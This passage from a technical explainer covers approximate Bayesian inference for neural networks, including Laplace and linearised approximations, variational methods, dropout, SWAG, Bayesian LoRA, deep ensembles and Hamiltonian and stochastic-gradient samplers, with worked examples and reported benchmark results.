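$$H=\begin{pmatrix}101&100\\100&101\end{pmatrix},\qquad H^{-1}\approx\begin{pmatrix}0.5025&-0.4975\\-0.4975&0.5025\end{pmatrix}$$

The variance of the prediction is 0.01 at the training input. At $(1,-1)$ it is still 2, its value before training, because the data constrain the sum of the weights but not their difference.

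The spread at an unfamiliar input can thus come entirely from the prior. With a prior variance of 4, the variance at $(1,-1)$ would be 8. Practitioners choose $\gamma^2$ on held-out data or by maximising the Laplace estimate of $p(D)$, which needs only the training set:

$$\log p(D)\approx-\mathcal{L}(w^*)+\tfrac{M}{2}\log 2\pi-\tfrac12\log\det H$$

Here $M$ is the number of weights. Antorán Cabiscol (2024), in *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning*, found that this way of choosing the prior conflicts with standard training practice, including early stopping and normalisation layers, and developed corrections. Free libraries automate the other steps. Daxberger and colleagues wrote one for PyTorch, and *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) credits that library with prompting a lot of new research. *laplax* (2025) automates the same steps in JAX.

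### What the cheaper versions ignore

For the ResNet-18 image classifier, with 11.2 million weights, the full matrix has 125 trillion entries and would fill about 500 terabytes. In practice, people drop most of the entries. The storage formulas below follow *Bayes without Underfitting* (Miani, Roy and Hauberg, 2024), except the one for the full matrix. The third column applies the formulas to a single layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, except in the last row.

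| Version | Numbers to store | Example | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | $M^2$ | 69 billion | Only what a Gaussian cannot express |
| Kronecker-factored | inputs² + outputs², for each layer | 524,288 | Correlations between layers, and some within them |
| Diagonal | $M$ | 262,144 | All correlations |
| Last-layer | (last-layer weights)² | 26 million for 512 features and 10 classes | Uncertainty in every earlier layer |

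In the small example, the diagonal version keeps only the two diagonal entries, both 101, so each weight gets a variance of 1/101. The prediction then has a variance of 0.02 at both inputs. That is twice the correct value at the training case and a hundredth of the correct value at $(1,-1)$, where a warning would be most useful.

The Kronecker-factored version approximates a layer's block of the curvature matrix by the Kronecker product $Q\otimes W$, which multiplies each entry of $Q$ by the whole matrix $W$. $Q$ summarises the activations entering the layer, and $W$ summarises the curvature with respect to its outputs. Since $(Q\otimes W)^{-1}=Q^{-1}\otimes W^{-1}$, for a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs the computer inverts two matrices of 512 rows instead of one with 262,144. The factorisation is exact for a linear layer and a single training case, but not over many cases, because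 a sum of Kronecker products is generally not itself a Kronecker product.

Daxberger and colleagues made the last-layer version the default in their library. It keeps the earlier layers fixed and uses them only to convert images to features. The Gauss-Newton matrix is exact for the final linear layer. But if the earlier layers give an unfamiliar casting the same features as an ordinary one, both get the same spread. An explanation computed from the draws also misses any variation in the earlier layers. The memory saving disappears when there are many classes. With 1,000 classes and 512 features, the last layer's matrix alone takes about a terabyte.

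Miani and colleagues tested whether accounting for correlations between weights improves uncertainty estimates, using a network with 4 million weights. They trained it on portraits, left out three kinds of face, and tested whether the variance of its outputs was higher for those faces. Guessing would score 50%. Diagonal Laplace, which ignores correlations, scored 54% for bald people, 57% for people with glasses and 45% for people with moustaches. A version that kept the strongest correlations among all the weights scored 80%, 74% and 64%. Antorán Cabiscol's thesis used a larger network, a ResNet-50 with 25 million weights, and 1.2 million ImageNet photographs, without assuming any weights were independent. The computation needed for the direct calculation grows with the cube of either the number of weights or the number of images times classes, and that product is 1.2 billion here. The thesis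 avoids this calculation by obtaining each draw with stochastic gradient descent, the algorithm used to train ordinary networks.

### Predicting with a linearised network

The obvious next step is to draw weights from the Gaussian and run the network with each set. Immer, Korzepa and Bauer (2020), in *Improving predictions of Bayesian neural nets via local linearization*, argue that this mixes two models. The Gauss-Newton matrix omits a term containing the network's second derivatives. That term is zero if the network fits every training case perfectly, which would be a sign of overfitting, or if its output is linear in the weights. Immer and colleagues take the second option. On their reading, the Gaussian is the posterior of a linearised network,

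$$f_{\text{lin}}(x,w)=f(x,w^*)+J(x)(w-w^*)$$

and the predictions should come from the same network. It is linear in the weights only, so its output can still depend on the image in as complicated a way as before.

For a yes-or-no outcome, the logit then has a Gaussian distribution with mean $m=f(x,w^*)$ and variance $v=J(x)H^{-1}J(x)^\top$. To get a probability, one has to average the sigmoid function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ over that Gaussian. The integral has no closed form, but replacing the sigmoid with the very similar probit curve gives

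$$p(y=1\mid x,D)\approx\sigma\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1+\pi v/8}}\right)$$

Suppose a casting's logit for "sound" has mean 3 and variance 4. The point-estimate network outputs $\sigma(3)=0.95$. The approximation divides the mean logit by $\sqrt{1+4\pi/8}=1.60$, which gives 1.87 and a probability of 0.87. The estimated chance of a defect rises from 0.05 to 0.13, above the inspection threshold of 0.10, so the casting goes to inspection instead of passing.

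This divisor depends on the input, unlike the constant in temperature scaling. It can't change the sign of $m$, so with two classes the more probable class stays the same.

The divisor also prevents the runaway confidence that Hein and colleagues proved for ReLU networks. As an input is scaled up, $m$ grows in proportion, but so does the standard deviation $\sqrt v$, so their ratio levels off. If both start from the values in the example, the probability approaches 0.92, which is below 1 but still far too high for a meaningless image. In *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) proved that a Gaussian over the last layer is enough to keep the limit below 1.

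### Why direct sampling underfits

Linearising the network usually gives much better predictions, even though it adds a second approximation to the Laplace one. Immer and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier whose logit is $5\tanh(wx+b)$. Its true posterior over $w$ and $b$ is lopsided, but the Laplace Gaussian is symmetric, so some draws land where the true posterior has almost no mass, and the original network then gives wildly wrong predictions. With the same draws, the linearised network's predictions are close to those from a long and accurate sampling run.

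In *Reparameterization invariance in approximate Bayesian inference*, Roy, Miani and colleagues (2024) give a more general explanation. Their example is the network $f(x)=w_1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_2x)$. Doubling $w_1$ and halving $w_2$ leaves the function unchanged, so equally good weights lie along a curve, but a Gaussian can only spread along a straight line. If training ends at $w_1=w_2=1$, the straight line touching the curve there consists of the points $(1+t,\,1-t)$. For an input of 1, the linearised network outputs $1+t-t=1$ at every point on this line. The real network outputs $1-t^2$, which is 0.75 at $t=0.5$ and 0 at $t=1$. The curvature along the line is zero, so the Laplace approximation is as wide as the prior in that direction, and large values of $t$ are common among its draws.

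Large networks have many such directions. A ResNet-18 trained on 50,000 images with ten classes has 500,000 training outputs, which can fix at most 500,000 of its 11.2 million directions. Along the remaining directions, of which there are at least 10.7 million, the draws vary as much as the prior allows. Roy and colleagues confirmed that adding training data reduces the problem for a network of fixed size.

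Their repair replaces the single Gaussian jump with many small random steps, and recomputes the curvature after each one so that the path can bend. Linearised Laplace amounts to taking the whole distance in one step. They compared the accuracy of the three methods on tasks with ten classes, where guessing gets 10%:

| Dataset | Direct sampling | Linearised | Small steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 14.6% | 92.6% | 98.7% |
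| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 9.8% | 86.2% | 90.6% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 71.7% | 86.3% | 90.5% |

Direct sampling looks tolerable on the photographs only because Roy and colleagues narrowed the prior there to get usable draws. They note that a narrow prior also shrinks the predictive uncertainty to almost nothing, which defeats the purpose of sampling.

Miani and colleagues proposed a different repair a few months later, and it keeps the opposite directions. The small-step method moves only where the training predictions change. The newer method moves only where they stay the same, in the null space of the Gauss-Newton matrix:

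$$q(w)=\mathcal{N}\big(w^*,\,\gamma^2UU^\top\big)$$

The columns of $U$ span the null space, so in the linearised network every draw makes the same predictions on the training data and underfitting is impossible. In the two-weight example, this posterior has a variance of 0 at the training input and 2 at $(1,-1)$, compared with exact values of 0.01 and 2. A posterior restricted to the other direction would have variances of 0.01 and 0, and would not show that the second input is unfamiliar.

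Real networks don't separate so cleanly. The small-step method distinguished clothing from digits with a score of 91%, compared with 76% for linearised Laplace. In principle, though, uncertainty about unfamiliar inputs should lie in the null space. The method's drawback is that it assumes noise-free labels. If experts disagree about some castings in the training set, the posterior should leave some spread for those castings too, and Miani and colleagues say they have not solved that case.

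$U$ is too big to store for a large network, so the algorithm starts from a random vector and removes the part that would change the predictions for one batch of training data. It repeats this for each batch, cycling through the data several times, which takes about as much computation as the same number of passes of ordinary training. For an image transformer with 28 million weights, Miani and colleagues used a looser version that preserves each training case's loss instead of its predictions. Accuracy fell from 72.6% to 71.6%, while the score for recognising unfamiliar photographs rose from 75.1% to 75.6%. The method can therefore run on a network of this size, but the benefit was small for the effort.

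### Variational inference

The Laplace approximation looks at the curvature at a single point. Variational inference chooses a whole family of distributions $q(w)$, usually Gaussians, and searches it for the member closest to the posterior. It maximises

$$\mathrm{ELBO}(q)=\mathbb{E}_{w\sim q}\big[\log p(D\mid w)\big]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(w)\,\|\,p(w)\big)$$

The first term rewards draws that fit the data. The second, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far $q$ has moved from the prior. The sum works as an objective because

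$$\log p(D)=\mathrm{ELBO}(q)+\mathrm{KL}\big(q(w)\,\|\,p(w\mid D)\big)$$

The left-hand side doesn't depend on $q$, so raising the ELBO must bring $q$ closer to the posterior, and nobody has to compute $p(D)$.

The expectation is over a distribution that itself changes during training, which makes its gradient awkward. The standard solution is to write each draw as

$$w=\mu+\sigma\odot\varepsilon,\qquad\varepsilon\sim\mathcal{N}(0,I)$$

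where $\odot$ multiplies element by element. The randomness now sits in $\varepsilon$, which has a fixed distribution, and ordinary backpropagation gives the gradients:

$$\nabla_\mu=\mathbb{E}_\varepsilon\big[\nabla_w\log p(D\mid w)\big],\qquad \nabla_\sigma=\mathbb{E}_\varepsilon\big[\nabla_w\log p(D\mid w)\odot\varepsilon\big]$$

These are the gradients of the first term. The second term has a simple formula when both distributions are Gaussian. Each training step draws one $\varepsilon$, runs the network on a batch of data, and updates $\mu$ and $\sigma$ together.

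This form of $q$ makes the mean-field assumption that the weights are uncorrelated, each with its own mean and variance. In the two-weight example, the best mean-field Gaussian, like diagonal Laplace, has a variance of 1/101 for each weight and gives a variance of 0.02 at $(1,-1)$, where the correct value is 2. The divergence heavily penalises any $q$ that puts mass where the posterior has almost none, and an uncorrelated Gaussian can avoid this penalty only by being narrow in every direction.

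Foong, Burt and colleagues (2020) proved a related limit in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*. If a ReLU network has one hidden layer, a mean-field Gaussian over its weights, and two clusters of training data on opposite sides of the origin, its output variance at the origin cannot exceed the sum of the variances at the two clusters. If the standard deviation is 0.1 at both clusters, it is at most 0.14 at the origin, however wide the gap between them. A factory that photographed only very thin and very thick castings would get no useful warning about medium ones. Deeper networks can represent higher uncertainty in the gap, but mean-field training still failed to find it in the paper's experiments. Miani and colleagues saw the same failure in Laplace approximations that drop most correlations. The null-space posterior, which keeps them, did widen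 between clusters.

Mean-field inference can underfit too, because it can force most weights to stay close to the prior. For example, on 50,000 images with ten classes, a network that assigns equal probability to every class has a total loss of $50{,}000\times\ln 10$, or about 115,000 nats. To do better than that, a network of 11.2 million weights can diverge from the prior by at most 0.01 nats per weight on average. For a weight with mean zero, this allows a standard deviation only about 10% smaller than the prior's. Practitioners often multiply the divergence by a small constant to relax this constraint, but the result no longer approximates the original posterior.

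For years this made variational training slower and less accurate than ordinary training. Shen, Daheim and colleagues (2024) reported a change in *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks*. Their optimiser, IVON, keeps a running estimate $h_i$ of the average curvature for each weight and sets the variance to

$$\sigma_i^2=\frac{1}{\lambda(h_i+\delta)}$$

with $\lambda$ normally the number of training cases and $\delta$ the strength of the weight penalty. At each step it draws one set of weights and computes the gradient $g$. The product $g_i\varepsilon_i/\sigma_i$ is a noisy estimate of curvature, so IVON can update $h_i$ without computing second derivatives. It then moves each mean by an amount proportional to $g_i/(h_i+\delta)$, with a small adjustment for the penalty. Adam, the usual optimiser, also divides by a running average of this kind, which is why the two cost nearly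 the same. Shen and colleagues trained GPT-2 and large image classifiers from scratch with IVON and matched or exceeded Adam's results.

IVON is still a mean-field method. Fadel, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *VIKING*, found that on CIFAR-10 it learned nearly identical variances for all the weights, although the data constrain some directions far more than others. Their alternative carries the null-space idea into variational training. Its covariance has two adjustable numbers:

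$$\Sigma=\sigma_{\text{null}}^2\,UU^\top+\sigma_{\text{data}}^2\,(I-UU^\top)$$

The first sets the spread in directions that leave the training loss unchanged, and the second sets the spread in all other directions. Unlike the pure null-space posterior, this posterior can keep some uncertainty on the training data.

On CIFAR-10, VIKING reached 87.7% accuracy, compared with 83.5% for IVON and 82.4% for the ordinary network. Fadel and colleagues also list 89.4% for last-layer Laplace, which matches the figure in Miani and colleagues' earlier experiments. The ordinary network scored 89.4% in those experiments too, so the figure is weak evidence about which method is better. On a ten-class selection from ImageNet, with a network of 21.7 million weights, VIKING reached 88.7% and IVON 87.6%, but IVON's score varied by more than two points between runs. VIKING is slower because each draw requires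 several extra backward passes.

### Monte Carlo dropout and SWAG

Dropout was introduced to reduce overfitting. It switches off each unit with some probability $r$ at every training step, and all units normally stay on for prediction. Monte Carlo dropout keeps switching units off at random during prediction. It runs the same input through the network perhaps 20 or 50 times, averages the predicted probabilities, and uses their spread as a measure of uncertainty. The method needs no retraining if the network was trained with dropout.

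Gal and Ghahramani (2016) interpreted dropout as approximate Bayesian inference in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*. Switching off a unit sets all its outgoing weights to zero, so each pass uses a random set of weights. Under the distribution $q$ of these weights, each unit's outgoing weights are either all at their learned values or all zero. They showed that training with dropout and a weight penalty approximately maximises the ELBO for this $q$.

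Osband objected in 2016 that the spread does not shrink as data accumulate, as a posterior's should. A small calculation shows the problem. Suppose that a model must predict a constant whose observed value is always 1, and that it adds up $K$ equal units, each of which is off half the time. Let $a$ be the average output, with the usual rescaling for dropped units. The variance is $a^2/K$, and training minimises the expected squared error

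$$(1-a)^2+\frac{a^2}{K}$$

With 100 units, the best $a$ is 0.99 and the standard deviation is 0.10. Neither value depends on the number of observations, so ten measurements give the same error bar as ten million. Doubling the number of units does make it narrower. With a single unit, the model predicts 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5, no matter how many times the value 1 has been observed.

One reply is to learn the dropout rate $r$ from the data, as Gal, Hron and Kendall did in *Concrete Dropout* (2017). With more data, the learned rate falls, and so does the spread. Another reply is that many uses only need to rank cases by uncertainty. Dropout did well in Band and colleagues' referral test, where the width of the error bars did not matter. The width does matter for a rule that compares the spread with a fixed number, as the high-confidence sets of Ries and colleagues do. Foong and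 colleagues also proved that a network with one hidden layer and dropout cannot be more uncertain between two clusters of data than it is at the more uncertain cluster.

SWAG, introduced in *A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (Maddox, Izmailov and colleagues, 2019), fits a Gaussian to weights recorded during training. It continues training an already trained network at a fairly high learning rate, so that the weights keep moving around the minimum, and records them at regular intervals. The average of the recorded weights becomes the mean of the Gaussian. Their variances, together with the last 20 or so deviations from the mean, give a covariance that includes some correlations between layers. Storing these for a ResNet-18 takes about a gigabyte. The width of the Gaussian depends partly on the learning rate, which is chosen for other reasons, so it can only roughly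 match the width of the posterior.

### Gaussian posteriors for language models

A language model with billions of weights is too large for most of these methods, but people seldom retrain all of it. They add low-rank adapters (LoRA), which leave a weight matrix $W_0$ fixed and learn a small correction:

$$W=W_0+BA$$

If $W_0$ has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds 16.8 million weights, while a rank-8 adapter, in which $B$ has 8 columns and $A$ has 8 rows, holds 65,536. The smallest version of Llama 2 (2023) has 7 billion weights, and adding rank-8 adapters to two matrices in each of its 32 layers adds 4.2 million. A posterior over the adapter weights is about as hard to handle as one for a mid-sized image classifier.

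*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2023) applies the Laplace approximation to adapters after ordinary fine-tuning, using Kronecker factors and linearised prediction. Each adapter matrix has one side of length 4,096, so one of its two Kronecker factors has 16.8 million entries. The 128 large factors together would have more than 2 billion, hundreds of times the number of adapter weights. The method, Laplace-LoRA, therefore keeps only a low-rank approximation of each large factor. With ten directions per factor, the approximations take about 5 million numbers in total. On multiple-choice commonsense questions, Laplace-LoRA made the fine-tuned Llama 2 much better calibrated with little change in accuracy.

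Later methods learn the Gaussian during fine-tuning. *Variational Low-Rank Adaptation Using IVON* (Cong, Daheim and colleagues, 2024) replaced the usual optimiser with IVON for the same 7-billion-weight model, and accuracy rose by 2.8 points while calibration error fell by 4.6 points. Their follow-up, *Improving LoRA with Variational Learning* (2025), fine-tuned the newer Llama 3.2 with 3 billion weights and improved accuracy by 1.3 points and calibration by 5.4 points, more than with Laplace-LoRA. *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models via Stochastic Variational Subspace Inference* (Samplawski, Cobb and colleagues, 2025) puts a distribution on only as many numbers per adapter as the adapter's rank, and adds about 1,000 parameters in all.

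So few random numbers are enough because fine-tuning sets are often small. A set of 1,000 yes-or-no questions can fix at most 1,000 of the 4.2 million directions in the adapters, and the prior determines the rest. *Training-Free Bayesianization for Low-Rank Adapters of Large Language Models*, by Shi, Wang and colleagues, takes advantage of these undetermined directions by searching for the largest variance that does not noticeably harm a finished adapter's performance. This is practical, but the resulting variance depends on how much harm the user accepts as well as on the data.

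Adapters also have the symmetry that Roy and colleagues blame for underfitting, since doubling $B$ and halving $A$ leaves $BA$ unchanged. A posterior over adapters covers only the uncertainty from fine-tuning. If pretraining left an error in the billions of fixed weights, all the draws share that error and can agree closely on a wrong answer.

Sommer and Rügamer consider all such approximations too rigid, because a network's posterior has many separate peaks and a Gaussian around one solution describes at most one of them. They argue that sampling now takes about as long as training and recommend testing it on mid-sized problems, including adapters.

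## Approximations built from many networks

Many of the peaks in a network's posterior are copies of one another. Swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with their weights, changes the point in weight space but not the function the network computes. A layer of 512 units therefore has more than $10^{1166}$ equivalent arrangements, and an approximation can ignore the copies without loss. Other peaks belong to networks that fit the training data about equally well but in different ways. One network may recognise defective castings by their surface texture and another by the shadows in their cracks, and the two will disagree about a casting with a normal texture and odd shadows. A Gaussian wide enough to cover both peaks would place most of its draws elsewhere in weight space, where networks usually fit the data badly.

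### Deep ensembles

The simplest way to reach several peaks is to train the network several times. A deep ensemble is a set of $K$ networks with the same architecture, each trained from different random initial weights and with a different random ordering of the training data. The prediction is the average of their probabilities, as for posterior draws. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell introduced the method under this name in 2017. Training and prediction both take $K$ times the computation of one network. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) still describes this as less demanding, in most cases, than training a variational network or sampling from the posterior.

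Training reduces the loss step by step from the initial weights, so different initial weights can lead to different minima. In the earlier example with two weights and one training case at $x=(1,1)$, the gradient of the data's loss is the same for both weights, so training changes their sum but their difference keeps its initial value. If the initial weights come from the prior, with a variance of 1 each, the members' predictions at $(1,-1)$ have a variance of 2, the same as under the true posterior. At the training input, their variance is 0, while the posterior's is 0.01.

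This agreement is fragile. If the weight penalty that corresponds to the prior is added and training runs to convergence, every member reaches the same solution and the variance is 0 for every input. An ensemble's spread therefore depends on the initial weights and on when training stops, neither of which appears in Bayes' rule. Large networks have many minima, so ensemble members usually stay different even with a penalty. But *Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures* (2025) describes keeping the members' functions different as the method's main difficulty, and reports that random initial weights and shuffled data are enough only for some problems. Repeatedly raising the learning rate to collect several members from one training run saves time but makes the members more alike.

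### Whether an ensemble approximates the posterior

*Deep Ensembles from a Bayesian Perspective* (2021) argues that an ensemble is approximate Bayesian inference, with the posterior replaced by equal point masses at local maxima:

$$q(w)=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\delta(w-w_k)$$

A Laplace approximation describes the width of one peak of the posterior, while an ensemble describes the positions of several. *A benchmark study on reliable molecular supervised learning via Bayesian learning* (2020) cites a finding by Fort and colleagues that an ensemble's members sit at different peaks, and combines ten networks for that reason. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, 2021) found that ensembles came closer than variational inference to the predictions of a very long sampling run.

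The objection is that the point masses have no width and may have the wrong weights. Suppose that 90% of the posterior lies in a region where networks predict a 0.02 probability that a casting is defective, and 10% in a region where they predict 0.60. The correct average is 0.078, which is below the threshold of 0.10, so the casting passes. If half of all random starts lead to each region, a large ensemble averages 0.31 and the casting goes to inspection. Adding members does not help, because the share of members in a region depends on the share of random starts that lead there.

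Sommer and Rügamer conclude that an ensemble is a valid approximation to the posterior only in special cases. They cite *A Rigorous Link between Deep Ensembles and (Variational) Bayesian Methods* (Wild, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2023), which describes ensembles and variational inference as optimisation over probability distributions. Wild and colleagues used this framework to design ensembles whose members interact during training, and proved that these ensembles converge to a well-defined optimum. The title of *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (2025) suggests a third view. Empirical Bayes chooses the prior that makes the observed data most probable. With no restriction on the prior, the best choice puts all its mass on the weights that fit the data best, and the posterior is then identical to the prior. This makes an ensemble formally Bayesian, but with a prior that reflects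 nothing anyone knew beforehand.

The dispute matters for rules that treat a share of the draws as a probability, such as the high-confidence sets of Ries and colleagues. It matters little for a decision that uses only the averaged probability, if that average is well calibrated.

In *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles*, Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues (2025) tested whether giving each member its own Gaussian improves an ensemble, as it should if the missing width is the main problem. They used two sets of photographs, a set of sentences and a set of molecules. For each combination of dataset and architecture, they trained 30 networks, grouped them into ensembles of 2 to 20, and added SWAG or a last-layer Laplace approximation around every member. The added distribution usually improved the predictions of a single network. With ten or more members, plain ensembles were better in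 almost every case on data like the training data, but the Bayesian versions remained slightly better at recognising unfamiliar inputs.

On the photographs, shrinking the Gaussians nearly always improved the large ensembles. One possible reason is that Jordahn and colleagues had tuned the width for each network separately. Averaging networks that disagree already lowers the prediction's confidence, so networks that are well calibrated individually can form an underconfident ensemble. Another possible reason is that these Gaussians are crude, so better draws around each member might still help.

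### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) samples from the exact posterior if it runs for long enough. It is the method behind the simulated dynamical system in Neal's thesis. The weights are the position of a particle that slides over a surface, and the height of the surface at $w$ is the training loss $\mathcal{L}(w)$, including the term from the prior. Each new draw takes four steps:

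1. Give the particle a random momentum $r$, with an independent standard normal value for each weight.
2. Simulate its motion in many small steps of size $\eta$, each of which updates the momentum, the position and the momentum again:

$$r\leftarrow r-\tfrac{\eta}{2}\nabla\mathcal{L}(w),\qquad w\leftarrow w+\eta r,\qquad r\leftarrow r-\tfrac{\eta}{2}\nabla\mathcal{L}(w)$$

3. Compute the total energy $H(w,r)=\mathcal{L}(w)+\tfrac12\lVert r\rVert^2$ at the start and the end of the trajectory.
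4. Accept the new weights with probability $\min\big(1,\,e^{H_{\text{start}}-H_{\text{end}}}\big)$. After a rejection, the old weights count as a draw again.

The unknown $p(D)$ cancels in this comparison. Perfectly simulated motion would keep the energy constant, and every proposal would pass. The acceptance test corrects for the errors that finite steps introduce. For example, a single weight with $\mathcal{L}(w)=w^2/2$ might start at $w=1$ with a momentum of 0.5 and a step size of 0.5. One step gives $w=1.125$ and a momentum of about $-0.03$. The energy rises from 0.625 to 0.633, so the probability of acceptance is 0.99. If the energy had risen by 2, the probability would be 0.14.

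The trajectory has to be long, or successive draws will be nearly the same network. For a spherical Gaussian with standard deviation $\alpha$, a trajectory of length $\pi\alpha/2$ exchanges position and momentum, which makes the new weights independent of the old ones. Izmailov and colleagues used this length with the prior's standard deviation as $\alpha$, because they expected the prior to set the scale of a large network's posterior. Their image classifier had a prior variance of 0.2 and a step size of 0.00001, so each draw took 70,248 steps, and each step needed a gradient over the whole training set. Three chains of 290 draws, including the 50 discarded from the start of each, required about 61 million passes through the data. Larger steps would have saved little, since a step size five times as large cut the average acceptance probability from 72% to 46%.

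### Stochastic-gradient samplers

Ordinary training avoids full passes by estimating the gradient from a small batch of cases, and stochastic-gradient samplers do the same. The simplest is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which Welling and Teh proposed in 2011. With $\hat g$ for the batch estimate of $\nabla\mathcal{L}(w)$, each update is

$$w\leftarrow w-\tfrac{\eta}{2}\,\hat g+\sqrt{\eta T}\,\xi,\qquad \xi\sim\mathcal{N}(0,I)$$

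At temperature $T = 1$ the chain targets the posterior, and at $T = 0$ the formula is ordinary stochastic gradient descent. Duffield, Donatella and colleagues (2024) show in *Scalable Bayesian Learning with posteriors* that this connection holds for a family of samplers, so adding the right amount of noise to ensemble training turns it into sampling. They also note that the added noise is very small when there is a lot of training data, so an ordinary ensemble is then already close to a sampler.

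These samplers accept a bias for two reasons. They leave out the acceptance test, which would need the loss over all the data, and the random choice of batches adds noise that the formula does not account for. The size of the bias is easy to work out if the true posterior of a single weight is a standard normal distribution. If the batch gradient has noise variance $V$, the draws settle at a variance of

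$$\frac{1+\eta V/4}{1-\eta/4}$$

instead of 1. A batch of 1% of the data gives a $V$ of about 100 when the model is correct. With $\eta=0.1$, the variance of the draws is then 3.6. A step size of 0.001 reduces it to 1.03, but the chain needs about 100 times as many steps to cover the same ground. Welling and Teh's solution is to decrease the step size gradually, which removes the bias only in the limit.

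In *Sampling from Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors with Symmetric Minibatch Splitting Langevin Dynamics*, Paulin, Whalley and colleagues (2024) reduce this bias with a sampler that goes through all the batches once and then again in reverse, so that much of the error cancels. They proved that for convex losses the remaining bias falls with the square of the step size.

Sommer, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?*, use mini-batch noise as their sampler's only source of randomness. The gradient changes the direction of the particle's motion but not its speed. This works if the noise is equally strong in every direction. On a ten-dimensional Gaussian test, unequal noise raised a measure of squared bias from 0.003 to 0.245, compared with 0.184 for SGLD. Rescaling each coordinate by an estimate of its noise reduced the measure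 to 0.038. The sampler also rejects any step with an unusually large energy error, because it fails badly on large networks without this check.

Sommer and Rügamer argue that this kind of bias matters less than a poor starting point or too few draws. A comparison by Paulin and colleagues supports this view. On a clothing-recognition task, their sampler and a version of HMC that keeps the acceptance test were about equally well calibrated, but the HMC version needed steps a hundred times smaller. However, the model was a logistic regression, whose posterior has a single peak.

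### Chains started from trained networks

A chain also has to find the regions where the posterior is high, and it may not leave a peak once it reaches one. Duffield and colleagues illustrate this with a two-dimensional posterior that has two separate peaks. A deep ensemble found both peaks but did not capture their widths, while a single chain explored one peak well and rarely crossed to the other. Several chains with different starting points captured both peaks and their widths.

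Current practice therefore begins with ordinary training. *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles* (2025) trains a deep ensemble, starts a sampling chain from each member, and pools the draws. Training finds good weights, so the chains only have to explore near them. The number of gradient evaluations per chain is set in advance, which makes the chains easy to run in parallel. This version needs full passes through the data, but the batch sampler of Sommer and colleagues does not.

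Paulin and colleagues keep each chain close to its start by adding a term $\lVert w-w^*\rVert^2/(2\rho^2)$ to the loss, where $w^*$ is an average of weights from the end of training and $\rho^2 = 0.02$. This makes sampling stable but limits how much uncertainty one chain can represent. In the two-weight model, with a prior variance of 1, the added term would reduce the variance at $(1,-1)$ from 2 to 0.04. Most of the uncertainty about unfamiliar inputs then has to come from differences between chains.

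Pooling also keeps the equal weighting of ensembles, because chains that never change regions do not measure how much of the posterior each region holds. Jordahn and colleagues chose the members' weights by how well they predicted held-out photographs and found them almost exactly equal. This suggests that ordinary training seldom produces a member that should be ignored, although equal predictive value does not imply equal posterior mass.

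### The case that sampling is now affordable

When Sommer and Rügamer put the cost of sampling at about that of training in May 2026, they assumed that each chain already had a good start. The cost used to be 10 or 100 times higher. They also collected results from large networks to show that the extra time pays off:

| Network | Measure | Baseline | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 11.2 million weights | Log predictive density, CIFAR-10 (higher is better) | -0.30 (ensemble) | -0.26 |
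| Vision transformer, 22 million weights | Log predictive density, Imagenette | -0.99 (ensemble) | -0.77 |
| Convolutional network, 73 million weights | Calibration error, CIFAR-10 (lower is better) | 0.014 (one averaged network) | 0.005 |
| Llama 3, 218 million of 8 billion weights fine-tuned | Recognition of unfamiliar text, AUROC (higher is better) | 0.80 (one network) | 0.95 |
| Same Llama 3 model | Loss on English text (lower is better) | 4.20 (one network) | 4.40 |

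The log predictive density is the average logarithm of the probability the model gives the true class. The ResNet-18's scores correspond to a geometric mean probability of 77% with sampling and 74% with the ensemble, and its accuracy was 91% and 90%, respectively. An older sampler, a version of SGLD that repeatedly raises and lowers its step size, did as well in the same experiment, so the improvement does not depend on the newest algorithm. The log predictive density improved more for the vision transformer, although its accuracy hardly changed.

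The baseline for the other two networks is a single network, so the comparison mixes the benefit of sampling with the benefit of averaging. Paulin and colleagues did not train ensembles of the 73-million-weight network because of the computation required. They did train ensembles of three smaller networks, with 64 training runs each, and sampling gave small gains in accuracy and clear gains in calibration over ensembles with the same number of members. Sampling took 40 passes through the data after 20 passes of training, so the same computation could have trained an ensemble three times as large.

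The Llama 3 result comes from Duffield and colleagues, who fine-tuned the last attention layer on science textbooks. They gave the model 100 scientific statements with the last word missing, in English and in Samoan, and tested whether its uncertainty distinguished the two languages. The AUROC is the probability that a random Samoan statement gets higher uncertainty than a random English one. Ten networks from ten parallel chains reached an AUROC of 0.95 with epistemic uncertainty and 0.90 with total uncertainty. Draws from a single chain gave no such improvement in epistemic uncertainty, which suggests that the separate chains mattered most. A plain ensemble of ten might have done nearly as well, but the experiment did not include one. The higher loss on English text means that the correct next token got a probability about 18% lower on average.

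The fairest comparison of computing time used a small network. Sommer and Rügamer predicted the noise of aircraft wing sections with a network of fewer than 1,000 weights, and measured the running time on ten processor cores. An ensemble needed 35 members to match a single chain of 1,000 draws, and took longer. This answers the objection about unequal computing time for that network, but ensembles may compare differently in networks thousands of times larger.

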